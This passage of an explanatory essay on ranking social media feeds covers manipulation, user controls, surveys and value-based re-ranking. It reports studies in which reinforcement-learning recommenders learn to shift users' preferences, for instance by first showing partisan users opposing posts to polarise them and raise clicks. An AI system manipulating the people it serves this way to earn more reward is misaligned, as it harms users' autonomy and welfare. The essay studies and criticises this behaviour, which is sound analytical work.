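People may still have settled views about some things. Ruth makes her complaint herself, repeatedly and in daylight. Nobody inferred it by correcting her choices, so a platform can act on it without a theory of her inner self. People's standing requests and repeated regrets carry real authority, but they cover only some of the decisions involved in ranking a feed. For the rest, a platform needs a justification other than the user's true preferences.

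Sugden would instead judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever those people turn out to want. In a feed, this standard would favour a wide supply of content and easy switching. It helps Ruth less, because she can already close the app.

### When influence becomes manipulation

Any order of items influences people, so influence alone can't be the objection to a ranking. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum compare manipulation with persuasion and coercion in *Online Manipulation* (2019). Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh, and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, but in both cases they know what is happening. Manipulation instead affects people's decisions in ways they aren't conscious of and couldn't easily discover, typically by exploiting some weakness in how they decide.

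Karen Yeung's *'Hypernudge'* (2017) explains why personal data makes nudging more worrying. A cafeteria that puts the salad in front of the lasagne gives every customer the same fixed nudge. A "hypernudge", in Yeung's term, is a choice architecture that a system keeps adjusting for each person, using that person's behaviour and data from everyone else. She argues that notice and consent don't settle whether such steering is legitimate.

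Personalised feeds are hypernudges, but so is a satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic, and few people would call that manipulative. Susser and colleagues set stricter conditions for manipulation: the influence must be hidden and must exploit a weakness. Most users know that software orders their feed, but hardly any could find out why a particular video appeared at a particular moment. A system that puts a close friend's wedding photos first doesn't exploit a weakness, but one that learned that a user watches longest when tired, and kept the fiercest arguments for after midnight, would meet both conditions. Some philosophers would still not call this manipulation unless somebody intended the result. Either way, the charge of manipulation applies to particular uses of ranking, not to personalisation in general.

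Telling Ruth about the midnight pattern would remove the secrecy, but she might still stay up, an unwilling viewer who knew exactly why she was watching.

### How a system can gain by changing its users

A system can exploit a person's weakness, or change what they want, without anyone planning it. This is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward over time. If the reward is engagement and people's preferences can change, changing them is one way to earn more of it.

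Suppose that changing a person costs C once, in clicks lost while the system shows posts they don't yet like, and raises engagement by g at every later step. Over H later steps, the net gain is:

gain = gH − C

The change yields a net gain whenever H is greater than C/g. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences who can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system could earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than the best it could earn without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal strategy changes the person's preferences.

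Making the system short-sighted removes only some of these incentives. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next step will promote it. A longer horizon may prevent this, and according to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this "user tampering". Tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect a user's preferences and would get more reward by doing so. The system "exploits" this opportunity if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition doesn't require intent from the system or anyone at the company.

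Commercial incentives can have the same effect even without reinforcement learning. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt (2022) argues that a system built to raise sales or advertising revenue will favour lucrative preferences, and so "co-produces" the preferences it is supposed to detect.

### The user before and the user after

When preferences can change, the instruction to satisfy them becomes ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now values every showing at −100, even those he would see after converting, but once converted he would value every showing at +100, even the one that converted him. Suppose showing him nothing is worth 0 and a single showing converts him. The table gives the value of ten showings.

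| Whose preferences count | Value of ten showings |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob's after the change | +1,000 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + (9 × 100) = +800 |

A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction moment by moment breaks even after two showings and is ahead after three. More data about Bob wouldn't show which version of him to trust, because the figures for both versions are already complete. The mathematics can't settle it either, since the same numbers would count as a success if the showings were violin lessons that Bob dreaded and came to love.

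Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what a system should maximise and find a serious fault in each. The table lists six of the rules.

| Rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Use the person's preferences at each moment | It can pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| Use only their final preferences | Converting Bob pays even with a single showing |
| Use only their initial preferences | A Bob who began as a conspiracy theorist would stay one, even if he later wanted out |
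| Use the preferences they would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| Look only one step ahead | Clickbait can still win |
| Use one set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |

Serving a user's initial preferences doesn't reliably protect the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he was.

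Human-centred ranking comes closest to the rule in the last row, using reflective endorsement to choose which preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues don't object to that rule if the chosen preferences lead to good results. But choosing them is difficult, because a system can serve an ambition that someone sincerely endorses and still leave them wishing it hadn't, as the example of the poet shows.

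They also propose a more cautious rule. It allows only strategies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have, and then picks a strategy that no other allowed one clearly beats. In Bob's case, the only strategy this rule allows is to do nothing. A ranking system can't do nothing, so a platform that adopted this rule would need to decide what counts as leaving the user alone.

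### Simulated and observed effects

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a system would learn to tamper. Their software made 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 0.1 chance of clicking on anything else. The researchers also programmed partisan users to become more likely to click on their own side's posts after seeing the opposing side's, up to a limit of 0.75, but left the software to learn this on its own.

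With left-wing users, the software spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. By the second half these users were more partisan, and the software showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, it mostly followed their existing tastes.

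This can increase total clicks. For example, thirty left-wing posts, each with a 0.4 chance of being clicked, would bring 12 expected clicks. If showing seven right-wing posts were enough to raise the chance to 0.75 for each of the remaining 23, the seven would bring 0.7 expected clicks and the 23 would bring 17.25, nearly 18 in total.

The researchers also tried a cruder method, which showed random posts for the first ten recommendations and then used only the source that had done best. It earned similar rewards, so a platform might lose little by avoiding deliberate tampering. However, the learning software learned to tamper each time they retrained it.

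Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose choices were more predictable, and so easier to cater for, when they had certain tastes. A system with a long horizon steered most of them towards similar tastes. The researchers then trained another version whose reward also counted how much users would have valued the same items under their initial preferences and under their "natural" preferences, the paper's term for those they would have developed with a random feed.

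| System | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the long-horizon system came to eagerly choose items that had no value to them when judged by their initial preferences. The added terms fixed this but cut engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree.

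They also showed that a platform might forecast such shifts before launching a new system. A model trained only on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen predicted their changing preferences nearly as well as a method given the simulation's true rules. The model still needed an assumption about how people choose among the items they see. The "natural" baseline is also questionable, since a random feed influences people too, and hardly anyone would choose to use one.

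Both simulations show what can happen under conditions the researchers chose. Carroll and colleagues say that they picked a setting in which a system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that systems in real settings may not do so. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Experiments have found that what people are shown can change the preferences and views they report. In the laboratory studies in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found that people's ratings of television programmes and jokes moved towards the rating the system had displayed. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew their polarising rule from a 2018 field experiment in which Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an account that shared opposing political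 views. Republicans became more conservative after a month, but the change among Democrats was not statistically significant, so the simulation goes beyond that evidence by applying the rule equally to both sides.

These experiments show that what people see can change what they like or believe, but not that a ranking system learns to cause such changes because they help it meet its objective. A platform could test for this by using long-horizon ranking for a random half of its users for a year and asking both halves, at the start and end, what they want to see. It would have to keep the first set of answers, because people whose tastes had shifted might not remember what they used to like.

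## How can a platform find out what its users value?

To rank posts by what users endorse, a platform can ask them, but questions interrupt people, and a company with a billion users can't interview each one. Platforms therefore use a range of methods, from one-tap surveys to instructions that users write.

### Surveys about single items

A platform can put a question under a post, such as "Do you want to see more like this?", and store the answer as a label for that person and that post. A willing user who sees 200 posts a day and answers one question a week still labels only one post in 1,400, so a model has to predict the rest from other people's answers.

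The wording of the question also matters. Someone might find a war report worth their time but unpleasant to read, and want no more like it this week. They would answer yes to "Was this worth your time?" but no to "Did you enjoy this?" and "Do you want more like this?", so the platform's conclusion about the post would depend on which question it asked. Naming a value directly doesn't remove the problem, because people may understand it differently. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Chinese commerce platforms and 10 people who work on the platforms' ranking systems, and found that the two groups started from different ideas of fairness.

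Pinterest asks users what they find helpful, beautiful or inspiring, and uses the answers to train the ranking models behind its home page, search and related items, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. Its engineers call surveys "an excellent avenue for de-biasing the system". Surveys may well correct for the pull of clickbait, but they add another bias if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Pinterest also chooses which qualities to ask about, so someone who mainly wants honest prices can't convey that by rating how inspiring a picture is.

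Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that companies may use surveys to gauge users' general sentiment but often don't use them to optimise feeds directly. Survey answers are noisy, frequent questions annoy people, and it is hard to collect enough of them for statistical significance.

### Surveys about the whole product

A platform can also ask users about the product as a whole, for instance how likely they are to recommend it to a friend. Each person gives one score, and the platform can average the scores of everyone who has a particular version of the feed. Comparing these averages can show which version people prefer, but not which posts made the difference.

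Detecting a small improvement takes many survey answers. Suppose 60% of users say they are satisfied, and a new ranking would raise this to 61%. By a standard rule of thumb, a test needs about 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01² = 38,400 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If 1% of users answer, the platform has to ask about 3.8 million users in each group.

A larger sample doesn't help if the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose 30% of a million users are annoyed with their feed, and 4% of them answer a survey, while only 1% of contented users do. The platform gets 12,000 answers from annoyed users and 7,000 from contented ones, so a feed that annoys 30% of its users appears to annoy 63%. Surveying ten million users would produce the same 63%. Researchers can correct for some differences by reweighting the answers. *How to Train Your YouTube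 Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) does this for a survey whose respondents were disproportionately young, using population figures for age and gender. A platform can't reweight by annoyance in the same way, because it has no population figure for how many users are annoyed.

The dating app Hinge asks people how their dates went through a feature called "We Met", which the Knight-Georgetown Institute presents as evidence that surveys don't have to be intrusive. A date is easy to remember, and a good one is close to what the person joined for. A recipe site could ask whether someone cooked the dish. It is harder to think of an equivalent for a general social feed, because people open it for many reasons and often for no particular reason.

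### "Not interested" and other buttons

A "not interested" button lets someone reject a post they have already seen. The platform learns only that they rejected that post, and has to guess whether they object to its topic, channel or tone, or to having seen it too often.

The best-known test of such buttons is Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, by Ricks and McCrosky (2022). Its 22,722 participants installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. When someone clicked it, the extension pressed a randomly assigned YouTube button in the background. The researchers then checked how often YouTube still recommended similar videos. YouTube objected that the study did not "take into account how our systems actually work", according to Bonggolto's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*.

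Liu and colleagues tested the same buttons with simulated users in August 2022. Each of 139 accounts watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic using a single method. The table shows their results beside Mozilla's, along with how many American YouTube users in Liu and colleagues' survey knew of each button.

| Button | Bad recommendations prevented, Mozilla | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage, Liu and colleagues | Users who knew of it |
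|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% | 94% |

"Not interested" came last in the test with Mozilla's volunteers and first in the test with simulated accounts. This is most likely because the volunteers went on using YouTube normally, and may have watched videos like the ones they rejected, while the simulated accounts pressed one button repeatedly and did little else. The button seems to work better for someone single-minded than for ordinary users. Even for the simulated accounts, no method significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a video while it plays.

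Among people who knew about the "Not interested" button and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them. If people with unwanted recommendations are as likely as anyone else to know about the button, about 46% of them have used it. Nearly everyone knew about the "Dislike" button, but it was among the least effective.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They set up simulated accounts that watched cooking videos, then copied their viewing history to other accounts to compare different behaviour from the same starting point. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". The 4.75% share was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no history of watching cooking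 videos. In fifteen further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced the topic's share more than skipping did in ten runs and did no better in five.

The researchers then had some accounts go back to watching the topic. It returned in eleven of the fifteen runs for accounts that had only skipped it, and in five for accounts that had used the button. This isn't necessarily a fault, since people do change their minds. But Ruth might reject the car-park arguments at lunchtime and watch one at midnight without having changed her mind, and TikTok would have the same data as if she had.

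Kaplan and colleagues warn that the effects may be smaller for real users, who have many interests and are less persistent. Users also have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. Even repeated use of such controls may not work. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2023 Panoptykon Foundation report about a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked for "less of this" more than 100 times and still got distressing medical posts.

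### Topic settings and plain-language instructions

Topic settings let people say what they want before a post appears. TikTok has sliders for seeing more or less of a category. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them make changes. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that the platform draws these topics from the person's activity in the app. Someone who wants to move away from their past behaviour therefore starts with a list based on it.

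The company also decides what users can request. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, noted that people couldn't use the new control to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Instagram tested more features later that month, but these still left out some of users' biggest requests, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*.

A topic is also a poor description of a value. Someone who cares about politics but hates shouting can't express this with a slider marked "politics". They could write it in a sentence, which several platforms now accept. The table combines details from Tech and Social Cohesion, Сизов's *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (2026) and Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026).

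| Platform | What a person can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Type what they want more or less of, in "Your Custom Feed" | Experiment under way before February 2026 |
| Threads | Post a public request that begins "Dear Algo" | February 2026 |
| Threads | Make a private request that lasts one, three or seven days | June 2026 |
| Facebook | Add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt | October 2026 |

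Elon Musk also announced that X users would be able to ask the company's chatbot, Grok, to adjust their feeds.

The time limits on requests in Threads suit passing moods but not lasting values. Someone who wants less stressful news during an exam week can ask for that and forget about it, but a person who always wants less stressful news has to repeat the request at least once a week.

Some evidence suggests that people like giving instructions this way. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, people in a 2025 study called CTRL-Rec who typed requests such as "more local news" reported more satisfaction and a greater sense of control than people who had only menus or sliders. Tech and Social Cohesion takes this as evidence against the view that users won't bother with controls. But the participants had agreed to join a study and had a control in front of them, so their responses are a poor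 guide to how many other people would look for one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes existing controls as "limited and underutilized", and recommends offering them at sign-up or after a major update instead of deep in the settings.

Users can also feel in control of a feed that doesn't follow their instructions. A platform could measure whether requests change the feed by delaying a random half of them for a week and comparing how much of the requested content users received in each half. It would also need to check how the ranking uses the requests. Сизов observes that companies can use customisation to raise engagement. For example, the system could use a request for baseball to find the baseball posts that will keep someone scrolling longest.

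### Inference from later behaviour

A platform can also infer what users value from what they do much later, such as whether they still use the app after a year or renew a subscription. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of a feature that reduces annoying notifications. Daily use may dip at first, but over several months people may become more satisfied and more likely to stay. Since waiting a year for every decision is impractical, companies look for short-term measures that predict the later outcome. Pinterest uses its survey scores as one such measure.

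Platforms need to check such measures against long experiments, but most run none that last longer than a business quarter. Picking the best result from many experiments also exaggerates the effect. If a company tests twenty changes that do nothing, and chance typically moves each result by about one point, the best-looking change will show a gain of nearly two points on average. To avoid this, the company can choose the winner using half the data and measure its effect using the other half. Even an accurate result would show only that people stayed, not what they valued or what the platform should change next.

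### Ideals, moods and missing opinions

Someone who answers carefully may still describe a feed they wouldn't use. The April 2026 study *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* examined this among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute, with a timer on screen, to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts from the same categories, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. With only ten coins, they had to prioritize and couldn't rate every post highly.

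Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but showed no such preference when scrolling. The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had it and excluded four who didn't. The time limit in the first task may explain part of the gap.

In the interviews, 20 participants built a news feed from 15 posts for an invented person, such as a young activist or a young conservative. Making a feed for someone else reduced the pressure to look good, but it also led participants to consider what that person should see instead of what they themselves wanted. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy as a value, and only five mentioned entertainment. The participants' feeds were even less similar to a feed ordered by engagement than random feeds were.

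Four participants built feeds much like the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know American news sources well enough to make one. If a platform had asked these two to rate posts one by one, it might have inferred the opposite of what they valued.

Some participants doubted that everyone has a settled view. One thought that many users "don't have a strong preference", and another that people might feel liberal on some days and something else on others. These are guesses about other people, but a survey should still let people answer "I don't mind" so that it doesn't record opinions they don't hold.

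Demanding questions also reduce participation. Of the 34 people who qualified for the interview, six declined and seven never booked a time or didn't turn up, although the interview paid $40 for about an hour.

### Deliberation by small groups

A platform could ask a few dozen people to spend a weekend deciding what its feed should favour, instead of asking millions a quick question. The group would hear from experts, debate, and agree on a set of principles. This gives people time to form a view if they don't have one. But the principles apply to everyone and provide no data about individual users outside the group, and by the end the members may no longer think like the users they represent.

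Groups also tend to agree on vague statements. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) criticises an exercise on the website pol.is, where participants submitted statements about how an AI system should behave and voted on each other's. Statements with broad support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Hardly anyone would object to these, but they wouldn't help a chatbot choose between two replies, or a ranking system between two posts.

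### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues propose a method that collects more specific values and records which ones people consider wiser. They define a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and that matters to them for more than practical reasons. For someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, wanting one that is open is merely practical, but wanting one quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects a value. If they prefer the Italian place to the Thai one because it is quieter, that preference depends on the options available, but the value behind it would still apply in a town with neither restaurant.

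The method has five steps:

1. Each participant picks a difficult situation. In the trial, these were three questions that someone might put to a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.
2. A chatbot asks the participant what should matter in the reply. If they offer a slogan, it asks what they paid attention to in a similar choice of their own, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.
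3. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant edits the card until it is right.
4. A language model writes short stories about people who move from one card's value to another's. Other participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If a majority agrees, the graph gains an arrow from the first card to the second, which applies only in that kind of situation.
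5. PageRank, a method Google developed for ranking web pages, scores the cards. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other cards that score highly.

PageRank can choose a different winner from a simple count of arrows. Suppose arrows lead from cards X, Y and Z to card A, and one arrow leads from A to card D. A wins the simple count by three to one. When each card has at most one outgoing arrow, as here, a card's PageRank score is 1 plus 0.85 times the total score of the cards that point to it. X, Y and Z therefore score 1 each, A scores 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. D wins because people judged it wiser than A, which had itself been judged wiser than three other cards.

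Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgements. Of the participants, 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought their own card's final position was fair. Among women who had considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank scores but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance.

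The high approval is encouraging, but the language model had a lot of influence. It drafted the cards and wrote the stories, which the researchers designed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Participants also approved cards from other situations as often as cards from their own, about 38% of the time. The researchers conclude that the values apply widely, but the cards may simply be hard to disagree with.

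### What would have to change for a feed

A feed would need different situations, such as opening an app in bed at midnight, in the week before an election or on the day after a funeral. It would also need a way to recognise them, because people usually explain their situation to a chatbot but not to a feed. Inferring grief from someone's behaviour would require profiling that many people would find intrusive. The platform could instead ask users, or use only obvious circumstances such as the time of day.

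The cards would also have to apply to whole feeds, whereas a chatbot can check one reply at a time. Turning a card into scores for posts and lists is a separate technical problem.

The graph also combines everyone's judgements, while a personalised feed is for one person. A platform could offer the highest-scoring cards as a menu and let each user accept, reject or edit a few. This would take much less than 15 minutes and let people disagree with the majority about what is wise. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet tested whether people would prefer a chatbot trained on the graph, so a platform would also have to test whether people were happier with the feed.

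## How is a stated value turned into a ranking?

When a user tells a platform that they value caring for others, the platform still needs a way to decide which of 200 posts to put first. Researchers have tried two approaches. One rates how strongly each post expresses caring and sorts the posts by those ratings. The other ignores stated values and uses people's behaviour to estimate which posts they were glad to have seen.

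### Scoring posts by the values they express

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues rate posts directly, using the same 19 values from Schwartz's theory as Epstein and colleagues. Schwartz holds that values are standards people apply across situations, whereas attitudes and norms tend to belong to particular ones. He arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and values on opposite sides conflict, as caring does with achievement. The circle has four groups: self-transcendence (such as caring and tolerance), conservation (security and tradition), self-enhancement (achievement and power) and openness to change (independence and novelty). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose the theory partly for this structure, because any ranking favours some values at the expense of others.

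For each post, the language model GPT-4o receives the text, images and link descriptions, along with definitions of the values and two examples that the researchers labelled by hand. It returns a rating from 0 to 6 for each value. A 6 means that the post strongly supports the value, and a 0 means that the post doesn't express it or contradicts it. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the software calculates:

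score = Σ (weight of each value × the post's rating for that value)

This is the same kind of sum as an engagement score, with values in place of predicted reactions. Tied posts stay in the platform's order.

| | Caring | Achievement | Score with weights 1 and −0.5 | Score with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Post B | 2 | 6 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

Someone who wants caring posts and is tired of boasting sees A first, while someone who likes both values sees B first. With the weight on caring at 1, B ranks above A once the weight on achievement passes one third. The sliders in the study moved in steps of 0.25, so moving the achievement slider one step, from 0.25 to 0.5, would reverse the order.

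Adding up ratings favours posts that express many values at once. A post that scores 2 on each of five values the person likes gets 10, while a post that expresses only caring, as strongly as possible, gets 6. An author who understood this could work family, country and hard work into every post. A post attacking tradition gets 0 for tradition, the same as an unrelated post, so turning tradition down to −1 demotes posts that praise it but doesn't promote posts that criticise it.

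Across about 4,500 posts, each labelled by at least four people, the model's rating was on average 0.95 points from the average human rating, while a single person's was 1.07 points from the average of the others. The model did at least as well as a person on 16 of the 19 values. It is therefore a good substitute for a typical rater, but people disagree about what posts express. On caring, a single rater was 1.62 points from the others on average, so someone who raises the setting for caring gets posts that other people find caring, and may not agree with them.

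### Could people recognise their own values?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could notice the change in ranking. In March 2025, 141 American users of X answered a 57-question survey about their values. Each person then compared two feeds side by side, four times. Both feeds showed twenty posts from about 270 in the person's own "For You" feed, but one kept X's order and the other ranked posts by one of the person's most important values. People correctly picked the feed with more of that value in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 89.7% for caring but 47.1% for avoiding upsetting others, though the second figure comes from only 17 people.

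In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more. After that first drop, extra sliders made little difference. The comparison between one slider and several was exploratory, and the main test found no significant steady decline with each extra slider.

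These rates include lucky guesses. If people who can't tell the feeds apart choose at random, a 76.1% success rate means participants could tell them apart in about 52% of trials. The equivalent figures for the second experiment are 45% with one slider and 23% with several. Most people who combined values therefore probably couldn't see the result of their choices, at least in twenty posts.

The weights also don't simply record people's values. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the average correlation between their weights and their survey answers was 0.39. Interviews with 13 others suggest some reasons. One person turned up achievement to get posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned it down, expecting Twitter to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. Both choices made sense, but a platform that treated the weights as a list of these people's values would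 get them wrong.

The researchers compared the re-ranked feeds with X's order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau averaged 0.06 across 188 feeds, so on average about 53% of post pairs were in the same order. Hedonism and stimulation were the strongest values in X's order, and re-ranking raised self-transcendence values the most.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. That goes further than the evidence, because a random shuffle would also have a tau near zero. X had already picked these posts for their predicted engagement, so its selection could serve some of a person's values even if its order doesn't reflect them. A small follow-up gives weak evidence that the order helps a little too. People who could move every slider recognised their feed in 69.4% of trials when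 the alternative was a random shuffle, and in 61.0% when it was X's order.

The engagement filter also limits what the sliders can do. If X supplies no posts about achievement, turning up the achievement slider has no effect. A platform could apply the weights earlier, when it selects candidates from all available posts, which would probably change the feed much more.

Recognising a feed also doesn't mean being better off with it. Someone could correctly identify the feed full of caring posts and still find it cloying after ten posts. Participants used the system in a single session, and the experiments measured recognition and effort, not whether people would choose to keep the new feed.

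### A longer list of values

Schwartz's list leaves out some things people want from a feed, such as humour and accuracy. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) started with 145 values from six sources, including psychologists' lists and research on Reddit and Weibo communities. They removed values that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content and control over the recommender, and values that depend heavily on the individual viewer. They then merged values that often appeared in the same posts, which left 78.

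Merging similar values is important in a weighted sum because, if two values pick out the same posts, a person who raises the weight of both counts one quality twice. The final list still has both "Helpful" and "Usefulness", so some double counting probably remains.

Alexandria is a browser extension that rates posts 0, 1 or 2 on the chosen values and re-ranks about 70 posts from X at a time, using the same kind of sum. Loading takes five to ten seconds. In a check on 12 of the values, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.45 points, compared with 0.61 for a single person's ratings.

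The researchers randomly gave 257 X users either the whole library or the values from one of the six sources. People with the whole library set weights on about 38 values each, nearly half of it. They gave equality an average weight of 0.07, compared with 0.50 among people whose shorter list included it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options replaced equality with more precise values, such as tolerance. They may well be right, and 10 of the 12 people they interviewed preferred the larger library. But the weight a platform records for equality then depends on which other values it offers. The order in which values appear may also matter, since the most widely used value, "Knowledge, informativeness", was one of the five that the extension showed first.

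### Treating value as hidden

People who never touch a slider still leave evidence of what they value, though each piece is unreliable. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, adapt a method that social scientists use to measure things they can't observe directly, such as quality of life. They define a hidden variable V, which is 1 if a person values an item and 0 if they don't, and estimate:

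P(V = 1 | everything the person did with the item)

This is the probability that the person valued the item (V), given their behaviour. The platform can't estimate it from clicks and likes alone, because it never observes V. It also needs an "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning it is willing to assume. The researchers applied the method to Twitter's notifications, using the "See less often" button as the anchor and assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

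The method needs three further assumptions:

- People press the button at different rates for items they value and items they don't, whatever else they have done.
- None of the other recorded behaviours depends on whether the person pressed the button.
- Once someone has pressed it, the actions that led up to the press reveal nothing more about whether they valued the item.

The calculation is then fairly simple. For notifications that people clicked on, it comes to:

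P(V = 0 | click and retweet) = P(V = 0 | click) × (press rate after a click and a retweet) / (press rate after a click)

Suppose that 35% of clicked notifications have no value to the person, and that people press "See less often" on 2% of the notifications they click but only 0.2% of those they also retweet. The chance that a retweeted notification has no value is then 35% × 0.2/2 = 3.5%, so the chance that the person valued it is 96.5%. Only the ratio of the press rates matters, so the method can work even if people rarely press the button. If a redesign halved both rates, the estimate would stay the same, but the platform would need more data to measure it as precisely.

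The 35% has to be estimated separately. Milli and colleagues compared notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm with others sent at random. They assumed that people valued half of the chosen notifications and none of the random ones. If people clicked 10% of the chosen notifications and 7% of the random ones, the share of clicks on chosen notifications that people didn't value would be 0.5 × 7/10 = 35%.

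This is the weakest step, partly because some random notifications will be about close friends. The researchers also acknowledge that an algorithm trained to get clicks may raise the click rate for reasons unrelated to value. If better clickbait raised the click rate on the notifications it chose to 14%, the same formula would cut the share without value to 25%. The model would then treat a click as stronger evidence of value because Twitter had become better at provoking clicks.

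The researchers fitted the model to three days of data on all of Twitter's algorithmic push notifications, covering millions of users.

| Behaviour | Estimated probability that the person valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0 |
| Clicked on it | 0.65 |
| Watched a video | 0.77 |
| Stayed more than 6 seconds | 0.80 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
| Liked | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.96 |
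| Stayed more than 20 seconds | 0.99 |

These figures aren't ranking weights, but they give no reason to count a reply 27 times as much as a like, as Twitter's 2023 formula did.

The sensible-looking order is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers revised the model until its results made sense. A simpler version gave a click a "probability" of −1.19. People often click on a notification to see what it is before pressing "See less often", so the simpler version treated clicks made out of curiosity as signs of dislike. The researchers fixed this by letting a click affect the chance of pressing "See less often". They recommend comparing the estimates with survey answers, but did not do so.

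The model can score a long stay differently depending on whether a notification brought the person into the app, whereas a weighted sum would give it the same number of points either way. When a notification did bring someone in, staying active for a long time raised the probability of value from 0.69 to 0.91. When the person was already in the app, a long stay left the probability at about 0.64, because the notification probably wasn't the reason they stayed.

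To rank new posts, a platform could use these estimates as training labels, as it can with survey answers.

The choice of anchor determines what "value" means. Ruth might never press "See less often" at one in the morning, and a model anchored to that button would count her long stays as evidence of value. Rivals could also organise to press the button on a politician's posts. A like would be a poor anchor too, because people also use likes to bookmark posts or end a conversation.

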